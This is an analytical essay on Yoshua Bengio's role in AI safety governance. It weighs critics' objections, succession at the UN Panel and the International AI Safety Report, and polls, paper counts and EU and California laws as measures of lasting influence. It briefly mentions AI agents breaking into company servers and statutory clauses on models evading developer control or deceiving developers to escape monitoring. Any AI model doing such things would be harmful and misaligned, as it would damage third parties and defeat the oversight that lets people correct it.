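Some critics reject the emphasis on catastrophe and think Bengio's reputation gives it more weight than the evidence does. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* opens with his citation record. That record is good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, but much weaker evidence that he can estimate the chance of human extinction or that licences would work better than liability.

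LeCun made the complaint about authority directly in October 2023, when he wrote on X that Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He argued that the leading companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors who give their models away. On this view, respected scientists who warned of catastrophe would make a commercial interest look like concern for the public. LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta, his employer at the time, released its models openly.

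He also thought the fear was premature. In 2024 he wrote that before anyone worried about controlling AI much smarter than people, researchers needed at least the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He was referring to language models' poor understanding of the physical world. That argument now looks weak, because agents do not need to understand the physical world well to break into another company's servers. His point about open models has held up better, and it resembles Bengio's worry in 2023 about leaving the most dangerous research to a few laboratories.

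Daou (2026), in *Safety vs Innovation?*, found the differences between the two men more compelling than their agreement. Bengio responds to the claim that AI will soon stall by saying that nobody knows. In July he said that some researchers believed progress had reached a plateau, but that he saw no evidence of one. He accepted that companies might "hit a wall" the following month. Since rapid progress was also plausible, he argued, governments should choose policies that would hold up either way. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure the danger is remote, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on addressing it.

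Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make a different objection. In March 2023 they and two co-authors responded to the pause letter, which had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and neglected how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. In their view, talk of machines with minds of their own lets the people who build them escape responsibility.

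Bengio agrees with his critics more than the dispute suggests. He told Transformer that too little attention goes to the use of AI to build monopolies or to help politicians hold on to power against their opponents. In September he told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three global threats. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are also evidence against the fear that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

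But Gebru and Bender are right that an assessment has limited space and somebody has to decide what fills it. Under Bengio, the Report's second edition dropped several of the harms they care about, though the UN Panel now covers many of them. Ressa said the strongest directional claim in the Panel's July report was in the section on human rights and democracy, which called for rules on systems designed to persuade and manipulate people rather than on individual posts. If the Panel keeps working this way, it will answer these critics better than Bengio himself can. If it falters, the narrower Report will be the main assessment left, and their objection will be much stronger.

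### Who could take over

The UN Panel has the clearest rules for replacing him. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members elect the two co-chairs from among themselves and may elect up to three vice-chairs. Bengio's successor would have to come from a developed country unless Ressa left too. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* lists Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as a member, and he could therefore replace Ressa but not Bengio.

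The Panel's schedule does not depend on Bengio either. Mila reports that the Panel's next annual report is due to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Funding may be a greater worry than replacing him, since he used part of his June briefing to ask governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

The Report depends much more on Bengio, because British officials built both the chair's appointment and Mila's contract around him personally. It has lead writers but no vice-chair. According to Digital Watch, he promised in Delhi in February to keep supporting independent assessments, but that doesn't necessarily mean he will keep chairing this one.

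Several of Bengio's colleagues could do the job. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the 2026 edition, know how to produce the report but lack the standing that ministers valued in Bengio. Russell has the standing, but he signed the pause letter and would face the same objection about advocacy. Alondra Nelson might be the best choice because she is a social scientist and is less associated with warnings of extinction, though having run the White House science office under Biden would not help her with the Trump administration. 100 experts might not give their time as readily to any of them.

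If Bengio left LawZero, the board would mainly need a new scientific director, since Sam Ramadori already runs the organisation. Finding one would be hard, because the design is Bengio's and the two governments presumably backed it partly because of him. The published mathematics has many co-authors who could continue the work, but they might find it harder to raise the billions he wants.

Mila carried on after Bengio gave up its scientific directorship, which offers some reassurance. The institute appointed Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of his who had led a Google research group in Montreal. But Mila was long established by then, and Bengio stayed on as an adviser.

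Bengio would be easier to replace as a campaigner than in his other roles. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that "we drafted" the October letter on containment after talking to people in AI and security, so others can organise such efforts. Hinton would still attract reporters if Bengio stopped campaigning.

### The climate panel's chairs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had five elected chairs since 1988, and it continued its work after two of them left in difficult circumstances. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, lost the post in 2002. ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether he could be replaced, and the American government then withheld its support. Governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, by 76 votes to 49. He resigned in 2015 after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied.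 A vice-chair, Ismail El Gizouli, ran the panel until governments elected Hoesung Lee that October.

Pachauri's time in office is also the closest precedent for Bengio's mixture of roles. While he chaired the panel, he ran an energy research institute in Delhi, and critics attacked him for advising companies whose fees went to the institute. After reviewers found an error about Himalayan glaciers in the panel's 2007 report, the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, examined how the panel worked. In 2010 it recommended that a chair serve for only one assessment and that the panel adopt a strict policy on conflicts of interest. It also warned that leaders who advocated policies could only damage the panel's credibility. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

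By that standard, Bengio has already chaired the Report for too long, and he should not campaign for licences while he chairs it. The standard may be too strict for a young field. In 2023 few scientists had both his rank and his willingness to lead such a project, and if he had kept silent about policy, the public debate would have lost one of its best-informed participants. That excuse weakens with each edition, as more people learn how to produce the Report.

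The climate panel continued after its chairs left because governments owned it, elected its leaders and had deputies ready. Bengio's Report was set up without government ownership so that it could work faster, but it could still have a deputy chair, a fixed term for its chair and a public register of interests without slowing down. Bengio could also hand over the chair while he is still available to advise his successor, as he did at Mila. If governments and contributors stayed, that would be far better evidence that the Report can last than another edition under his name.

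## Which gains lasted, measure by measure

If press attention raised the standing of AI safety in 2023, the gains should have shrunk once reporters moved on, but if institutions contributed more than the press, the gains should have held or grown in the years before the breach of Hugging Face. Checking this requires figures from 2022, 2023 and as late as possible in 2026. Few measures have all three, and the record of press attention is the poorest.

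### Press attention

No standard count of news stories about catastrophic AI risk covers all three dates. The OECD monitors AI harms in the news, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. But the monitor covers harm of every kind. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and synthetic media. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, coverage of incidents has grown while falling as a share of all AI news, so a raw count would partly measure how much newspapers write about AI in general.

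Search data are no more reliable. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes a jump in Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" that began on 5 June 2025 and ended abruptly on 2 August. One reader suggested an EU consultation as the cause, but the dates fit poorly. The sudden start and end suggest automated searches or a fault in the data more than a change in public interest. Searches were growing steadily before and after the jump, which is evidence against the assumption that interest collapsed after 2023.

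*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts by researchers leaving AI companies over safety. Jan Leike's post on quitting OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Jacob Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days that September. Three posts are too few to establish a trend, and how far a post spreads depends on luck and on who shares it. Still, they suggest that attention was fairly low early in 2026 and very high by the autumn.

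Lichtenberg attributes the difference to causes unrelated to Bengio. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon therefore had an audience already annoyed with the industry. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true. On this account, the alarm of 2026 was a new wave with new causes, so it is weak evidence of how long the effects of the first wave lasted.

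### Public opinion

The best repeated poll on the subject asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It doesn't mention AI, so it measures who thinks of AI unprompted. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share of American adults who included it:

- December 2022: 7%
- April 2023: 12%
- April 2024: 15%
- December 2025: 24%
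- latest, in 2026: 34%

The Observatory recruits 300 people through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the latest figure would be about five points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The Observatory calls the method rough and puts little weight on the 34% alone.

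The April 2023 poll came after the pause letter and before the statement on extinction, so the series has no reading from the height of the alarm. But the next poll, after the statement, Bengio's Senate testimony and the Bletchley Park summit, showed little change. Awareness grew by nine points over the following 20 months, when governments were dropping the word "safety" from their summits. Under Anthony Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom, it would have fallen.

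The Observatory suspects that the latest increase came from faster AI progress and that summer's heavily publicized incidents. That is plausible. Most people will never read a scientific assessment, so if Bengio's institutions affected these figures at all, they probably did so through the news.

A larger survey series would be useful if it measured whether people fear losing control of AI. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes a repeated Ipsos poll from 2022 to 2025 on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and whether people trust the companies with their data. Someone could answer yes to both questions and still fear losing control of AI.

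### Researchers' opinion

Two good surveys of researchers fall on either side of the 2023 letters. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022* found that 69% already wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 70% did in autumn 2023. The second survey contacted researchers who had published at six leading venues rather than two, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied.

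At this sample size, a one-point difference amounts to no change, even after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Other answers moved slightly the wrong way for anyone hoping that the warnings had worked. The share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. About half a year after the pause letter, 35% of respondents said that slower progress than the current pace would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster. Most respondents (55%) thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

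Yet these researchers now gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They had apparently concluded from the new models that advanced AI was closer but not that it was more dangerous, whereas Bengio had concluded both.

The flat 70% may obscure some progress, because researchers were judging priority relative to the present. If society gave safety research more priority during 2023, a researcher who still wanted "more" was asking for a higher level than before. This explanation doesn't apply to the figure for extremely bad outcomes.

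Some researchers reject the survey's approach. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, telling Scientific American that the questions invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitations don't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good response to the concern about who replies, but it doesn't address van Erven's complaint, since people who have hardly thought about a question may pick 5% because it sounds modest.

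*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* (Karanam), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reports that 3% were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with the previous survey's result, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%.

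There is no comparable figure for 2026. The closest comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The institute asked different people a different question, so its figures can't extend the AI Impacts series. They suggest that much of the disagreement about AI's danger comes from disagreement about how fast it will progress.

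### Posts, papers and money

The number of people working full time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical work and about 500 did policy, advocacy and related work. The estimate is what its author calls an intuitive guess, made after checking team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The method can't produce a figure for 2023 because it assumes that each organisation has always been its current size. The later count also includes organisations that the earlier one missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

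LawZero, Bengio's laboratory, accounts for very few of the people in the 2025 count. It has 10, while the British government's AI Security Institute has 75. That institute grew out of the taskforce and summit of 2023, so its jobs are the clearest gain in staff from the first wave of alarm, and they still existed in 2025. Most of the other people work for companies, universities and nonprofits with no documented influence from the letters or Bengio's institutions.

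Published safety research grew even faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, from titles and abstracts, nearly 56,000 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Safety papers made up 1.0% of the total in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

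Researchers submit papers months before a conference accepts them, so they had sent in the 2023 papers before the statement on extinction came out. The first year that could fully reflect the events of 2023 was therefore 2024, when the share almost tripled. The 2026 papers also predate the breach of Hugging Face, so the share kept growing before that summer's news could affect it.

But the count defines safety broadly. The largest topics over the whole period are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. A company can use both to make a better product. The topics closest to Bengio's warnings about loss of control are scheming and deception, with 34 papers, and AI control, with 9. Together they make up less than 2% of the 2,328 safety papers. Much of the research on these topics appears outside conferences, so the true share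 is probably higher, but most of the growth is in work that language models would have led to anyway.

The results depend on how safety is defined. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a group that tracks scientific publications, uses a much broader definition and finds that safety made up about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, having grown by 312% over that period. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) finds that the number of papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024. In the conference study, safety papers rose from 101 to 370 over the same year. The boom was therefore specific to safety in the narrower sense, or at least to research that people had begun to describe that way.

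Dedicated safety organisations and funders were involved in a smaller share of safety papers as the field expanded, falling from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. That helps the field last, because a field spread across ordinary university departments doesn't collapse when one donor leaves. Bengio's old institute, Mila, led 46 of the papers, second only to MATS, a training programme that led 48, although the study assigned papers to Mila more readily than to companies.

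There is no consistent data series for funding. Open Philanthropy's grants, the £100 million for Britain's taskforce and the promise of up to C$300 million to LawZero cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading. The conference papers' acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next philanthropic funder 10 times, which suggests that among private donors the field still relied heavily on one. Of the gains covered here, the promise to LawZero depends most clearly on Bengio.

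### The European code of practice

At the end of 2023, no law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI was in force. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 edition of the Report that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into legal requirements. The main examples are the European Union and California.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that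 refuse must show that they comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Bengio chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the code, on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the chairs and vice-chairs turned their comments into successive drafts. Under the finished code, signatories must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what access it has. These three factors closely resemble the three conditions for loss of control in the Report's 2026 edition.

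The dates suggest that the link between the Report and the code was indirect. The Report's 2025 edition had only the first two conditions, and the third appeared in the code before it appeared in the Report. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that the same people worked on both. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Bengio's group, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, both advised on the Report's 2026 edition.

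The EU's AI Act also mentioned loss of control when the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim Report. The declaration signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 of the Act, part of the preamble that explains its purpose, repeats those words almost exactly and attributes them to "international approaches". The idea came into the law from a summit held at the height of the alarm, and a working group under Bengio later helped turn it into instructions that companies can follow.

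The code's first serious test began in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to restrict or recall a model. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had said that power was the earliest plausible way for a government to block a release. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would block one on safety grounds by 2030.

### One finding followed to California

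The Report's own influence is easier to trace in California, because officials there published the research on which they based a law. The relevant finding, from the January 2025 edition, is that AI systems might come to undermine human control.

On 17 June 2025 a working group appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It cites the International AI Safety Report and divides risks into the same three groups. The California report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, are in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the working group's three leaders, later joined LawZero's board.

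Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count as a critical incident. The law's opening findings mention the California working group and its report, but not the International AI Safety Report.

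The statute can be traced back through the California report to Bengio's Report, but that doesn't show that the finding on loss of control produced the clause. An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, is at least as likely a source. Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in February 2024, three months before the interim edition of Bengio's Report. It already covered harm by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and SB 53 has a similar clause. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction.

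Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. A group she helped lead could rely on a scientific assessment, but hardly on the pause letter. This is the best evidence that the Report helped where campaigning had failed, although SB 53 also passed because it required much less of companies. SB 1047 would have obliged them to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits for serious harm.

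California's law has survived the first quiet period, but the federal government could still undo it. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. His government can also restrict models without a safety law. It used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

### What the dates can and cannot show

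| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Latest | What the gain depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press attention to catastrophic AI risk | No consistent count | No consistent count | No consistent count; one post drew over 100 million views in September 2026 | Not a gain in standing |
| Americans who name AI as an extinction risk | 7% | 12% (April) | 34% (2026) | Press attention |
| Researchers who want more priority for safety research | 69% | 70% | No comparable figure | Neither |
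| People working full time on AI safety | About 400 | No count | About 1,100 (2025) | Mostly neither; press attention for the British institute |
| Safety papers at three main conferences | 1.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% (2026, incomplete) | Mostly neither |
| Largest public promise of money | None comparable | £100 million, British taskforce | Up to C$300 million, LawZero | Press attention for the first, Bengio's institutions for the second |
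| EU duties on severe risks from frontier AI | None in force | None in force | In force since August 2025 | Both |
| California's duties on the same | None in force | None in force | Took effect in January 2026 | Both |

The last column is a judgement, because dates alone can't establish a cause. ChatGPT, GPT-4, both open letters and the Bletchley Park summit all fell within 12 months, so a yearly measure will show the same rise whichever of them caused it. More capable models can also raise every measure at once, since they give reporters something to write about, researchers something to study and legislators a reason to act. Press coverage and new laws would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

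The two explanations also overlap. The summit owed something to the warnings, and the Report came out of the summit, so crediting the Report with part of SB 53 also credits some of the earlier alarm. Tracing specific wording partly avoids this problem. Recital 110 must have taken its phrase from Bletchley Park or from a common source, whatever else was happening that winter. Comparing legislatures would also help. The Report would deserve more credit if legislatures whose governments had nominated an expert to its advisory panel passed stricter laws than similar legislatures whose governments had not, though keen governments were probably more likely to nominate someone in the first place.

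The durability test is also limited because it isn't clear how far attention fell after 2023. Governments lost interest in safety summits, and Sharma's resignation drew fewer views than Leike's, but public awareness and searches kept growing. The papers, the posts and the two laws all made progress between 2024 and early 2026, before the second wave of alarm that autumn, so they didn't need headlines on the scale of 2023 or the second wave. How they would fare if the public stopped caring is still unknown.

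AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in 2025 it was still promising the results. Those missing results would be more useful than most, because they would show what researchers thought after the first excitement had passed and the interim Report had come out, but two years before any break-in by OpenAI's agents.
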